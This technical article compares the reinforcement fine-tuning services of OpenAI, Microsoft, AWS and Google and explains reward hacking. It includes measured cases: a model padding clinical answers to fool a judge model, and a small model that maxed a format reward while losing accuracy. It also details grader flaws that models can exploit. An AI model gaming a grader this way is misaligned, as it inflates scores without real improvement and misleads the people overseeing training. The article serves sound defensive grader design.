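# Reward-hacking guidance in the reinforcement fine-tuning documentation of OpenAI, Azure AI Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google

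## Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning and how models exploit graders

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a language model by scoring its answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. RFT needs only a way to tell better answers from worse ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning, the older method, needs finished answers for the model to imitate. RFT therefore suits tasks where people can check work more easily than they can write examples of it.

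Four companies have offered RFT as a hosted service: OpenAI, Microsoft in Azure AI Foundry, Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning platform. In a hosted service, the customer doesn't run the training infrastructure and, with closed models such as OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, never sees the weights. The customer does control the grader, which Amazon and Google call a reward function. A model can learn to score well on that grader without getting better at the task, a failure usually called reward hacking.

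### The training loop

A job starts from a file of prompts. The service draws a batch of them, samples several responses to each from the current model, and passes every response to the grader, which returns a numerical reward. The service then adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. It repeats these steps with the adjusted model and a new batch until the training data is used up or the customer stops the job. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describe essentially the same loop.

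Sampling several responses per prompt lets the service compare them with each other. AWS names its algorithm as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO); OpenAI mentions only "policy-gradient updates", the wider family to which GRPO belongs. In its standard form, GRPO takes the rewards g₁, …, gₙ of the n responses to one prompt and gives each response an advantage:

Aᵢ = (gᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

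Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the group mean is 0.25, the successful response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The services' advice on when to use RFT is consistent with this. OpenAI warns that RFT cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate. AWS recommends supervised fine-tuning first if rewards are consistently 0%, and says RFT may be unnecessary if they already exceed 95%.

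The formula includes a response's score but not how the response earned it, so a right answer reached by sound reasoning is reinforced as much as one that was guessed or one that exploited a flaw in the grader. Training also involves many attempts. The sample job request in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* specifies 16 responses to each prompt and 32 prompts per training step, or 512 graded responses before each update. If one of them uses a trick that raises its score, the update makes the trick more likely, and the next batch will probably contain more of it.

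### Who supplies what

The provider samples from the model, updates its weights, stores checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the run) and serves the finished model. Google and AWS train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights used with the original model. When the job ends, Google Cloud deploys the tuned model to an endpoint in the customer's project, while OpenAI's customers call their tuned models by ID through the ordinary API.

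The customer supplies the prompts, usually some reference answers, and the grader. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* includes a puzzle in which the model must replace the question marks in "1 ? 2 ? 3 ? 4 ? 5 ? 6 ? 7 ? 8 ? 9 = 100" with arithmetic signs. The data file contains the prompt and, in a separate field for the grader, one correct solution, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9. The puzzle has other solutions, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9. A grader that compared the response with the stored solution would mark that one wrong, while a grader that calculated the result would mark it right. The data file doesn't specify which grader the customer should write.

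On all four platforms, the customer decides what earns a high score, but the grader need not run on the customer's own machines. OpenAI and Microsoft run the customer's Python code in a restricted environment. Bedrock calls a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs. Google offers a sandbox for short pieces of code and also accepts a web service that the customer hosts on its Cloud Run platform.

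### Kinds of grader

A code grader scores a response by running a program. The example in Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for its tuning jobs, returns 1.0 if the response equals the reference answer and −1.0 otherwise. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also supply ready-made text comparisons, so customers can set up simple matching by filling in a form instead of writing a program.

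A model grader sends the response to another language model with instructions for scoring it. OpenAI's *Graders* gives a short prompt with instructions to output 1 if the response and the reference match exactly, 0.5 if they are somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* offers the same choice between custom code and a judge model hosted on Bedrock. Google calls the judge an autorater.

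A multigrader combines several scores with a formula. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. A string comparison checks the verdict, a model grader scores the explanation, and the reward is `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation`. Google's version takes a weighted average of the component rewards.

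A small choice in a grader's design can make it much easier to exploit. OpenAI's example checks whether the verdict equals the reference, but the same menu includes an operation that checks whether the response contains the reference. With that operation, a model that wrote "yes, no, needs review" as its verdict would get full marks for the verdict on every question in the file and on any new question.

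### The score and the quality behind it

Let g(x, y) be the grader's score for response y to prompt x, and let q(x, y) be the quality the customer wants from that response. A policy, π, gives the probability that the model produces each possible response to a prompt. Let G(π) and Q(π) be the averages of g and q over the prompts and the responses that π produces. Training raises G, and the customer hopes Q will rise with it, but the training loop does not take q as an input. q depends on the customer's own view, the judgment of experts, or what happens after deployment.

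Reward hacking is a rise in G without a rise in Q. An AWS best-practices post, which HKU SPACE republished as *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, similarly describes it as gaming the reward function without getting better at the real task. OpenAI also calls it "grader hacking" and introduces it as a weakness of model graders. But the definition also covers code graders, and the verdict example needs no judge model.

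*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under that definition, a proxy reward (here g) is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward (here q). Across all possible policies, this almost never holds, because it requires either that the two rewards rank every policy identically or that one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training.

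This is because G and Q are weighted averages, and shifting probability between responses can move them in opposite directions even when the grader ranks every response correctly. Suppose that wrong, half-right and right answers have a value q to the customer of 0, 0.1 and 1, and that the grader gives them a score g of 0, 0.9 and 1. A model that is right half the time and wrong half the time averages 0.5 on both measures. A model that always gives the half-right answer averages 0.9 on g and 0.1 on q. If the task is too hard for the model to be right every time, training on g can favor always giving the half-right answer.

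This result shows that a damaging policy exists, but not that a particular run, starting from a competent model and lasting a few hundred steps, will reach one. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), instead define hackability relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy's behavior, and it is hackable if optimizing it leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this condition, which in the notation above is Q(π_g) < Q(π₀), where π₀ is the base policy and π_g the policy that maximizes G. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from simulated traffic, where the true aim is to cut total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The optimized self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while the cars on the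 ramps stand still.

That threshold is too lenient for a paying customer, because a run that raises G but leaves Q unchanged has also failed. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes such a case on OpenAI's own service. OpenAI staff trained o4-mini to answer questions about patient cases with exactly one phrase, using GPT-4.1 as the model grader. Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, without any gain in clinical accuracy. The model had begun to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole management plans. When the correct response was "aspirin", it might write "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin" and then continue.

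### Overfitting is a different failure

An overfitted model does well on the prompts it trained on and poorly on new ones. It has picked up something particular to those prompts, such as the answers themselves. A hack can work on every prompt, because it exploits the grader, and the grader stays the same when the prompts change. Padding an answer raises the score for a patient the model has never met in training. The two failures therefore leave different traces:

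| Outcome of the run | g on training prompts | g on new prompts | q on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | rises | rises | rises |
| Overfitting | rises | flat or falls | flat or falls |
| Reward hacking that works on every prompt | rises | rises | flat or falls |

The middle column is enough to tell overfitting from a general hack, but telling a general hack from success requires the last column. A validation split scored by the same grader does not provide the results for that column.

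The services distinguish overfitting from reward hacking in different ways. OpenAI lists them as separate explanations for a misleadingly good result. AWS treats training rewards that rise while validation rewards fall as overfitting, consistent with the table. Microsoft tells customers that if the training and validation reward curves diverge significantly, the model might be reward hacking and the grader needs more work. Hacking can cause such divergence. For instance, if one label dominates the training file, a model can score well in training by always giving that label, but this will fail on a balanced validation set. Other hacks also work on new prompts, so a customer who relies on divergence alone to detect hacking will miss them.

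### A measured case

A small open experiment from 2026 provides numbers for the last row of the table. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about half a billion parameters, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The researcher used GRPO with eight responses per problem. The prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside a pair of tags. Every 20 steps, the researcher tested the model on 50 evaluation problems and recorded how often it used the tags and how often the last number in its response was correct.

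In one of three runs, the grader rewarded only the tags. In another, it rewarded the correct number appearing anywhere in the response, and in the third, it weighted correctness at 0.7 and the tags at 0.3.

| Reward | Tag use, step 0 → step 100 | Accuracy, step 0 → step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Mixture | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

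In the format-only run, g is tag use and q is accuracy, assuming the goal is to solve the problems. The grader's score reached its maximum on the evaluation problems while the model lost nearly all of its ability to answer them. Most of that loss had happened by step 20, when tag use was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060. The researcher explains that once almost every response earns the full format reward, rewards within each group no longer differ and no signal is left to protect accuracy. This explains why accuracy never recovered better than it explains the initial fall, which happened while tag use was still climbing.

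Few customers would reward format alone, so that run is an extreme case, and the other two are closer to practice. When only the correct number was rewarded, the model almost stopped using the tags, which would matter to a customer whose software reads the answer from between them. Rewarding both the correct number and the tags improved both.

The study is too small to show how often or how badly this happens. Each result comes from a single random seed, on a very small model with 100 training problems. The format-only run also used different hardware from the other two, and its starting figures differ from theirs by 0.03 to 0.05 although the model was the same. That difference is a rough measure of the noise. The fall of 0.2 in accuracy is well above it, but the gains of about 0.07 in the other runs are much less certain. Model size probably matters too. In a preliminary run with a 1.5-billion-parameter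 version of the model, rewarding only the correct number did not erode use of the tags, which rose from 0.230 to 0.398. The researcher did not report a format-only run on the larger model.

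## What each service offers and where its guidance is published

A customer who wants to start an RFT job in December 2026 probably has three services to choose from. Microsoft offered RFT as of the June 2026 version of its guide, and AWS and Google offered it as of the August versions of theirs. OpenAI will let some existing customers create fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027, but it appears to have retired the only model they could train with RFT.

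### OpenAI's closure in stages

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave six months' notice on April 22, 2026, that it would shut down o4-mini and a group of other older models on October 23. On May 7, it closed fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2, to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. After January 6, 2027, nobody can create a new fine-tuning job on the self-serve platform.

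The October date was the decisive one for RFT because OpenAI named o4-mini as the only base model for RFT in the June 4 version of its main guide. The shutdown notice also covered fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, so customers stood to lose their finished models on the same day they lost the ability to train new ones.

A customer reading the guide could easily have missed that o4-mini was due to be shut down. OpenAI wrote that existing users could create jobs "for the coming months" and that tuned models would remain available until their base models were deprecated. But OpenAI defines a model as deprecated once it announces the model's retirement, and it had announced o4-mini's six weeks earlier. The guide linked to the timeline with the shutdown date, which left less than five months to use a model trained in early June.

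The o4-mini shutdown seems to have gone ahead on time. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* four days later that OpenAI had withdrawn several models on October 23, naming versions of GPT-4 and o1 but not o4-mini. By November 18, OpenAI had removed o4-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which still included models due to close in December and later. If OpenAI had postponed the shutdown, o4-mini should still have been on that list.

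OpenAI doesn't seem to have offered a replacement. Its *Changelog* lists no new base model for fine-tuning between late May and November 5. Unless OpenAI added one without announcing it, or after that date, customers have been unable to start an RFT job since October 23, ten weeks before the official end of job creation. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but it doesn't mention training as part of that offer.

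OpenAI also scheduled Evals, its platform for testing models, to close on November 30. Every RFT job automatically created a record there of the prompts, responses and scores from each validation step, and OpenAI's main guide recommended inspecting those records. Existing evals were to become read-only on October 31. On November 18, OpenAI listed the platform as read-only and had not changed the closing date. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published on December 1, also gives November 30 as the scheduled date. OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool.

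OpenAI is shutting down the judge models on a similar schedule. In the August version of its graders guide, OpenAI allowed nine models as judges in a model grader. Four, including o4-mini, were due to shut down on October 23. o3 is due to follow on December 11, and the remaining four, all versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on January 14, 2027. A customer who moves a grader to another service may therefore need a new judge, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the old one's.

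### Microsoft Foundry

Azure AI Foundry, now called Microsoft Foundry, is the closest substitute for OpenAI's service because it trains OpenAI's models and uses almost the same format for graders. Customers can specify the same string comparisons, write a Python function with the same two inputs, and combine the scores with the same kinds of formula, so most of OpenAI's advice on graders also applies on Foundry.

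Microsoft first offered RFT as a preview, which it described in *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, a page that was online in July 2025. By June 15, 2026, Microsoft listed two models, o4-mini and GPT-5, as generally available for RFT, although customers can train GPT-5 only by invitation, through their Microsoft account team.

The data format changed between the two versions. During the preview, Microsoft told customers to end each training example with a reference answer. The current guide requires the last message to come from the user and material for the grader to go in separate fields. A customer who finds the older page through a search engine could prepare a dataset in the wrong format.

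Microsoft (2026) announced in a blog post on April 16, 2026 that customers could train o4-mini from at least 13 Azure regions at lower per-token rates. It also added GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano as judges. A Foundry customer should therefore be able to repeat OpenAI's experiment on patient cases by training o4-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, though OpenAI's own customers probably no longer can. Two months after the announcement, Microsoft's main guide still listed only GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges.

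Microsoft is also testing an endpoint grader, which sends each response to a web service for scoring. It would suit a customer whose grader needs a programming language other than Python, or data that the restricted Python environment can't reach. In June it was in private preview, and Microsoft had not published its interface.

Microsoft's guide gives no retirement date for either RFT model. OpenAI's dates don't apply, because Microsoft sets its own. In February 2026, Microsoft announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that existing customers could train gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini for longer, and advertised this as available only on Foundry. The company had already promised extended support for fine-tuned models after their base models retire.

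Before starting, a Foundry customer therefore needs to learn from Microsoft the last day for training the model and the last day for running it. Both are near-term concerns, because OpenAI has apparently shut down o4-mini in its own API and plans a December 11 shutdown of the GPT-5 version that Foundry uses for RFT.

### Amazon Bedrock and Google

On August 26, 2026, AWS listed three models for RFT on Bedrock: its own Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none of the other three services listed any. Customers can train Nova 2 Lite only in AWS's Northern Virginia region and the other two only in Oregon, which may rule Bedrock out for organizations that must keep their data in Europe.

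Bedrock customers can upload a dataset or reuse logs of their existing model calls. AWS supplies grader templates for Lambda code and for judge models. It offers no ready-made text comparisons, but customers can write their own in Lambda.

Google's service is part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. On August 19, 2026, Google Cloud listed two models for the service, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Customers could use both only through v1beta1, a beta version of the API, so code written for the service may need changes later. Google offers training in one American and one European region.

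Google accepts prompts with images and audio for both models, and with video for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the other companies' examples are text tasks. Customers can choose between two levels of reasoning during training. They can also start an RFT job from a model they have already tuned, whether by supervised fine-tuning or by an earlier RFT job. This matters for reward hacking because a second job would start with whatever behavior the model learned in the first, including any ways of exploiting the old grader.

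### Where the warnings are

OpenAI puts its warnings mainly in reference documentation. In the main guide, the term "reward hack" appears under "Evaluate the results", after the sections on defining a grader, preparing data and creating the job. OpenAI cautions there that a model may "produce high scores without actually being correct". The graders guide has a section called "Grader hacking" and, near the end, a short tip on preventing it.

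OpenAI gives more practical detail in two other places. The notebook on model graders, which contains the patient-case experiment, is for developers who already understand the basics of RFT. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* collects example tasks with their prompts and graders. In one, for semiconductor design, the model has to turn instructions into working code.

Microsoft's main guide contains one sentence on reward hacking, in the part on interpreting training results. The April blog post introduced a separate best-practices guide on designing graders, preparing data and avoiding common mistakes. Microsoft also publishes a fine-tuning skill, which is a set of instruction files that a coding agent can load when it helps with a task. One of those files deals with reward hacking, but customers who set up their jobs by hand have little reason to open it.

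AWS explained reward hacking in a best-practices blog post in April 2026. Four months later, Amazon Bedrock's main page on reinforcement fine-tuning still did not mention it, although the page lists best practices.

Google does not mention reward hacking in its overview either. Its closest remark is that RFT can help with creative writing if the customer has "a well-designed reward function", perhaps one involving human feedback or expert evaluation. Google describes the kinds of reward on a separate page, so its documentation may include a warning elsewhere.

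Where a guide places its warning about reward hacking matters partly because the grader is part of the request that starts a job, so a customer who finds a flaw in it afterwards has to pay for another run. A customer who follows OpenAI's guide in order reaches the explicit warning only after the first run is over. Foundry automatically pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000, so a job with a faulty grader can cost that much before the service intervenes.

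OpenAI's guide gives one relevant piece of advice much earlier, in the section on when to use RFT. There, OpenAI tells customers to make their tasks "guess-proof", since a model can otherwise earn rewards by luck. A customer could follow this advice and still write a grader that rewards padded answers.

An incomplete warning can also lead customers to look at the wrong evidence. AWS and Microsoft both direct attention to diverging reward curves, but a hack that works on every prompt won't make the curves diverge. A customer who had read only Bedrock's main page would have no reason to suspect a problem when both curves rise, whereas Microsoft's sentence at least gives the customer a term to search for.

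One sentence about reward hacking beside the instructions for writing a grader, with a link to a fuller explanation, would reach the customers who most need it without making the main guide much longer. Those customers have never heard of reward hacking, so they won't know to look for it in a blog post or a skill file. A full treatment of grader design would make the main guides hard to use, since they also have to cover file formats, settings and prices. A guide that doesn't use the term can still give useful advice. AWS tells customers to begin with 100 to 200 examples and check that the reward function is correct before scaling up, which could expose many exploitable graders.

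The table gives the latest position that each company's documents support. In the last column, "warns" means that the document discusses reward hacking.

| Service | RFT models | Kinds of grader | Status | Guidance documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, apparently shut down on October 23, 2026 | Text comparison, model grader, Python code, multigrader | Closed to new organizations since May 7, 2026; all job creation ends January 6, 2027 | Main RFT guide (warns); graders guide (warns); model-grader notebook (warns); use-case guide |
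| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini; GPT-5 by invitation | Text comparison, model grader, Python code, multigrader; endpoint grader in private preview | Generally available as of June 15, 2026; no retirement dates in the main guide | Main RFT guide (warns in one sentence); best-practices guide; fine-tuning skill (warns) |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Code on Lambda, model grader | Available as of August 26, 2026, in one US region per model | Main RFT page (no warning); guide to reward functions for Nova; April 2026 blog post (warns) |
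| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Text comparison, code in a sandbox or on Cloud Run, model grader, weighted average | Available through a beta interface as of August 19, 2026 | Overview (no warning); reward functions page; quickstart; technical reference |

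## Writing the grader

Microsoft tells RFT customers to "invest disproportionate effort" in the grader. OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS publish principles for designing graders. Google Cloud's quickstart shows how to connect a grader hosted on Cloud Run, but neither the quickstart nor the Google Cloud overview explains how to design one.

Some of the advice is hard to find. Microsoft keeps its best-practices guide in a GitHub folder of demos for a private preview, though it summarized the guide in its April blog post. It gives more rules in its fine-tuning skill, which has a separate file on choosing a grader, giving partial credit and setting pass thresholds. AWS divides its advice between the Bedrock user guide and the April 8, 2026 best-practices post on its blog.

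| Company | Advice | Can a customer act on it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Make the task guess-proof | Yes: split classes into subclasses, or ask for open answers |
| OpenAI | Balance the labels | Yes |
| OpenAI | Give smooth scores | Partly: no guidance on how much credit a wrong answer should get |
| OpenAI | Make the grader hard to "loophole" | No |
| AWS | Keep scores normalized and "non-exploitable" | Only the first half |
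| AWS | Strip formatting from numerical answers | Yes |
| AWS | Add strict length penalties if needed | Partly: no formula |
| Microsoft | Use the simplest grader that works, preferably a deterministic one | Yes |
| Microsoft | Require critical intermediate steps | Yes |
| Microsoft | Give partial credit for outcome, tool use and safety | Partly: no weights |

"Hard to loophole" and "non-exploitable" describe the grader a customer wants without explaining how to write it. AWS pairs "non-exploitable" with "normalized", but the two properties are largely unrelated. Putting scores on a common scale helps a customer combine several of them, but it doesn't make a flawed grader harder to exploit. In the standard GRPO formula, multiplying every reward by ten or adding a constant to all of them leaves the advantages unchanged. AWS repeats the same guidelines word for word in *Setting up reward functions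 for open-weight models*.

### Advice that customers can follow

OpenAI gives the most concrete advice on guessing, suggesting in its use-case guide that developers add more classes to a multiple-choice task or ask for short open-ended text. This matters because RFT samples several responses to each prompt. With four options and 16 responses per prompt, as in Google's sample job, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of producing at least one right answer, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. With 50 classes, the chance falls to 28%.

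Open answers are even harder to guess, but they usually need a more tolerant grader because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. In the patient-case experiment described earlier, which used open answers, the model learned to exploit the grader's tolerance.

OpenAI also warns against data in which one label dominates, but its own example has this problem. In its six sample questions for the security task, the correct verdict is "yes" four times and never "no", so a model that always answered "yes" would get two-thirds right. OpenAI describes the data as purely illustrative.

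To fix this, it proposes balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight. Weighting may fail if the customer applies it in the grader, because doubling every reward for a rare-label prompt also doubles the standard deviation within that prompt's group, so the GRPO advantages stay the same. Repeating the rare examples in the training file, or finding more of them, avoids the problem.

Microsoft recommends deterministic checks by default and judge models only for open-ended or subjective output. This advice is easy to follow and removes one source of noise, because code always gives the same response the same score, but it doesn't prevent hacking. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a copy of Microsoft's skill, mentions an experiment in which Python code checked the structure of programs during training and a judge model evaluated them. The two scores differed by more than 0.24. Microsoft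 treats the gap as reward hacking, but graders this different might also disagree about a model that had never trained on either.

AWS's advice on parsing numbers shows how a code grader can become too lenient. The AWS post, as republished by HKU SPACE, recommends removing commas, currency symbols and percentage signs, then looking for an answer in the required format and using pattern matching if that fails. This stops the grader from rejecting "$990" when the reference is "990". But if the pattern matching searches the whole response for the reference, it would accept a list of every number in the problem. Taking only the last number is safer. Removing percentage signs also makes 5% equal to 5, which would be wrong for some tasks.

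OpenAI's error handling creates a less obvious weakness. According to its graders guide, OpenAI gives a grade of 0 if the customer's Python code raises an exception or returns an invalid number, or if a judge's output isn't numeric. OpenAI also suggests in the guide that a judge could return −1.0 for responses that fail some condition. If a customer's code gives −1 for a wrong answer, a response that crashes the code scores higher than an ordinary mistake, and training will favor malformed output. Customers can prevent this by keeping every score at or above zero.

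### Combining a label with an explanation

OpenAI's example grader for the security task gives half the reward for the verdict and half for the explanation. Suppose that model A gets 40% of the verdicts right and has learned to write explanations that a lenient judge always gives full marks. Model B gets 70% of the verdicts right, and its explanations average 0.6. These figures are illustrative, as are the rewards calculated from them:

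| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 40% | 70% |
| Average explanation score | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| verdict × explanation | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| verdict × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation) | 0.40 | 0.56 |

With OpenAI's formula, the worse model scores higher. Multiplying the two parts instead puts B slightly ahead, because an explanation adds to the score only if the verdict is right. B averages 0.42, assuming its explanations are equally good whether its verdicts are right or wrong. If they are better when the verdict is right, which seems likely, the average will be higher, up to 0.60.

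The formula in the last row also gives a wrong verdict zero, but it gives a correct one at least half the maximum score. It separates the models more clearly because it depends less on the judge.

A lenient judge is a realistic assumption for OpenAI's example, which uses GPT-4o. The judge receives the security policy, the reference explanation and the model's explanation, but not the question or the verdict, so it can't check whether the explanation supports the verdict. The rubric deducts marks for missing details but not for unnecessary ones. In one of its worked examples, the response "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest" scores 0.5, although the fictional company's policy never mentions encryption in transit.

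Under OpenAI's formula, a response with a wrong verdict earns at most 0.5 and a response with a right verdict earns at least 0.5, so the grader never scores a wrong verdict above a right one. Model A can still have the higher average score, for the same reason as in the earlier example with half-right answers.

Training can also push a model toward A's behavior. Suppose all four responses to a hard question have the wrong verdict, and their explanations score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. OpenAI's formula gives rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Under standard GRPO, the last response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct response gets when the other three score zero. The model learns to write the explanation that scored well, along with a wrong verdict. If the grader multiplies the verdict and explanation scores instead, all four responses earn zero and none is reinforced.

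AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026), which covers a related service, explains the underlying principle that a reward term contributes nothing to the advantage when it is the same for every response in a group. In the all-wrong group, the verdict term is constant, so only the explanation term affects the advantage.

The same principle applies to one of OpenAI's tool-use examples, which gives half the reward for calling a function named `get_acceptors` and half for passing the right arguments. The function name is the same on every prompt, so once the model always calls it, that half adds 0.5 to every score and provides no further training signal. A customer could then see an average reward of 0.6 when only 20% of the calls have the right arguments.

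Changing the weights is a simpler fix than multiplying. In the example above, B overtakes A once the verdict counts for more than about 57% of the reward. But the right weight depends on how far the judge can be fooled, which the customer doesn't know in advance. Any additive formula also still rewards a good explanation of a wrong verdict.

OpenAI's multigraders support multiplication, so a customer could enter `compliant * (0.5 + 0.5 * explanation)` as the formula. Bedrock customers can calculate the same thing in Lambda. Google's built-in option combines scores only as a weighted average, so its customers would have to do the multiplication in their own grader code.

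### Partial credit and strict scoring

OpenAI recommends "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp". The case for this is strongest for hard tasks. If the model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the service samples 16 responses per prompt, 44% of these groups of 16 will contain no success, and under pass/fail scoring they contribute nothing to training. With a 1% chance, the figure is 85%. Partial credit makes those groups useful, but it also lets the model earn reward without succeeding.

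AWS's post shows how generous partial credit can be. For mathematical reasoning, AWS suggests a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A response with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer might get 0.8, depending on how much the customer wants to penalize the error. A correct final answer would then add only 0.2, so a model that earned this partial credit every time would outscore one that was right 70% of the time and earned nothing otherwise.

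Code can compare a final number with the reference, but scoring the reasoning for the 0.8 usually takes a judge model, which AWS recommends for checking free-form reasoning. Most of the reward would then depend on the judge model, the part of the grader that is easiest to fool.

The effect on training depends on which responses are in the same group. The next table shows the standard GRPO advantages for a group of four responses: one correct, two with partly correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and one with nothing right.

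| Response | Advantage if partial credit is 0.8 | Advantage if partial credit is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.91 | +1.69 |
| Partly correct reasoning, wrong answer (each of two) | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| Nothing right | −1.69 | −0.91 |

With partial credit at 0.8, training makes the wrong answers more likely even though the model also found the right one. At 0.2, it makes them less likely.

A customer can lower partial credit without necessarily weakening the training signal on hard prompts, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation. If every final answer in a group is wrong and half the responses earn partial credit, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the credit is 0.8 or 0.2.

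This holds only if the service normalizes rewards within each group. AWS's post recommends standardizing them over each batch, which would make a credit of 0.2 count for less than a credit of 0.8. OpenAI's and Google's guides don't specify a formula.

Small credits are also risky because, in a group with no correct answer, normalization turns any difference in score into a full-strength update, and the model moves toward whatever earned the credit. A weak check is therefore most dangerous on prompts that the model almost never solves. Leaving those prompts out of the first run, or replacing them with easier versions, has little downside.

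Choosing prompts of suitable difficulty greatly reduces the need for partial credit. In its skill, Microsoft advises customers to aim for a 30–50% failure rate on the base model. Another version of the skill, which Microsoft lists as "finetuning", gives 25–50%. If every prompt had a failure rate in either range, at least 99% of groups of 16 would contain both successes and failures, and the model could learn plenty from strict scoring. Real datasets are less uniform. With an average failure rate of 40%, the model could always solve 60% of the prompts and never solve the rest, and then no group would be useful.

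Microsoft also suggests lowering the pass threshold if no responses pass. This reduces the failure rate by changing what counts as success, so customers should first read some of the responses that would newly pass. Microsoft also suggests simplifying the task, which doesn't change the standard for passing.

In its April post, Microsoft lists partial credit for outcome, tool use and safety as a defense against reward hacking. Scoring several things makes it harder to get full marks with a single trick, but it can also create easy marks. If safety were worth a quarter of the reward, an agent that took no action might earn that quarter on every prompt.

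A stricter defense in the same list is to have the grader require critical intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that must check whether a colleague is available before escalating a problem to them. A customer can enforce this by giving zero reward to any escalation without a check. The model might still learn to run the check and ignore the result, so the grader should also confirm that the chosen colleague was available.

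The choice between smooth and strict scoring therefore depends on what the customer can check reliably. Partial credit is fairly safe when code can verify each part, for example with unit tests, provided the tests cover the behavior the customer needs. It is riskier when a judge has to decide whether an explanation or chain of reasoning looks sound.

### How OpenAI revised a hacked grader

OpenAI's May 23, 2025 notebook, the source of the patient-case experiment, is the most detailed account of grader design from any of the four companies. It covers three graders for the same task, including the one the model hacked.

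The first grader compared text, giving 85% of the reward for fuzzy similarity to the reference and 15% for an exact match. The scores were smooth, but that helps only if they rise as the answers get better, and these often had little to do with medicine. "Hypopituitarism" earned 0.48 when the answer was "pituitary adenoma", largely because the two share many letters. The reward stagnated during training, and OpenAI concluded that the signal wasn't rich enough.

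OpenAI then switched to GPT-4.1 as a judge. The rubric awarded 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for a condition in the same disease family and 0.15 for partly overlapping terms. It deducted 0.10 for a completely unrelated answer. The judge added up every item that applied, to a maximum of 1.0.

This rubric encouraged padding, because each extra phrase was another chance to match one of the items and nothing penalized length. The judge was given only the reference and the response, so it could not enforce the one-phrase instruction. OpenAI had checked the rubric against the base model's answers, using o3 in place of medical experts, before the trained model began to pad.

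For the third grader, OpenAI used examples of the hack to rewrite the rubric. The judge now assigns each response to one of six levels of clinical similarity, from the exact concept (1.00) to an unrelated one (0). That level determines 90% of the score. The other 10% comes from edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the response into the reference. The grader deducts 0.05 for a missing word such as "acute" or "left".

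The most important change is choosing one level instead of adding up items, because a response can no longer collect points from several items. Edit distance adds a small penalty for padding. If the reference is "aspirin", the response "aspirin" would score 1.00. The response "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin" would score about 0.92 if the judge treated it as the same concept, or 0.78 if it treated the additions as a harmless difference.

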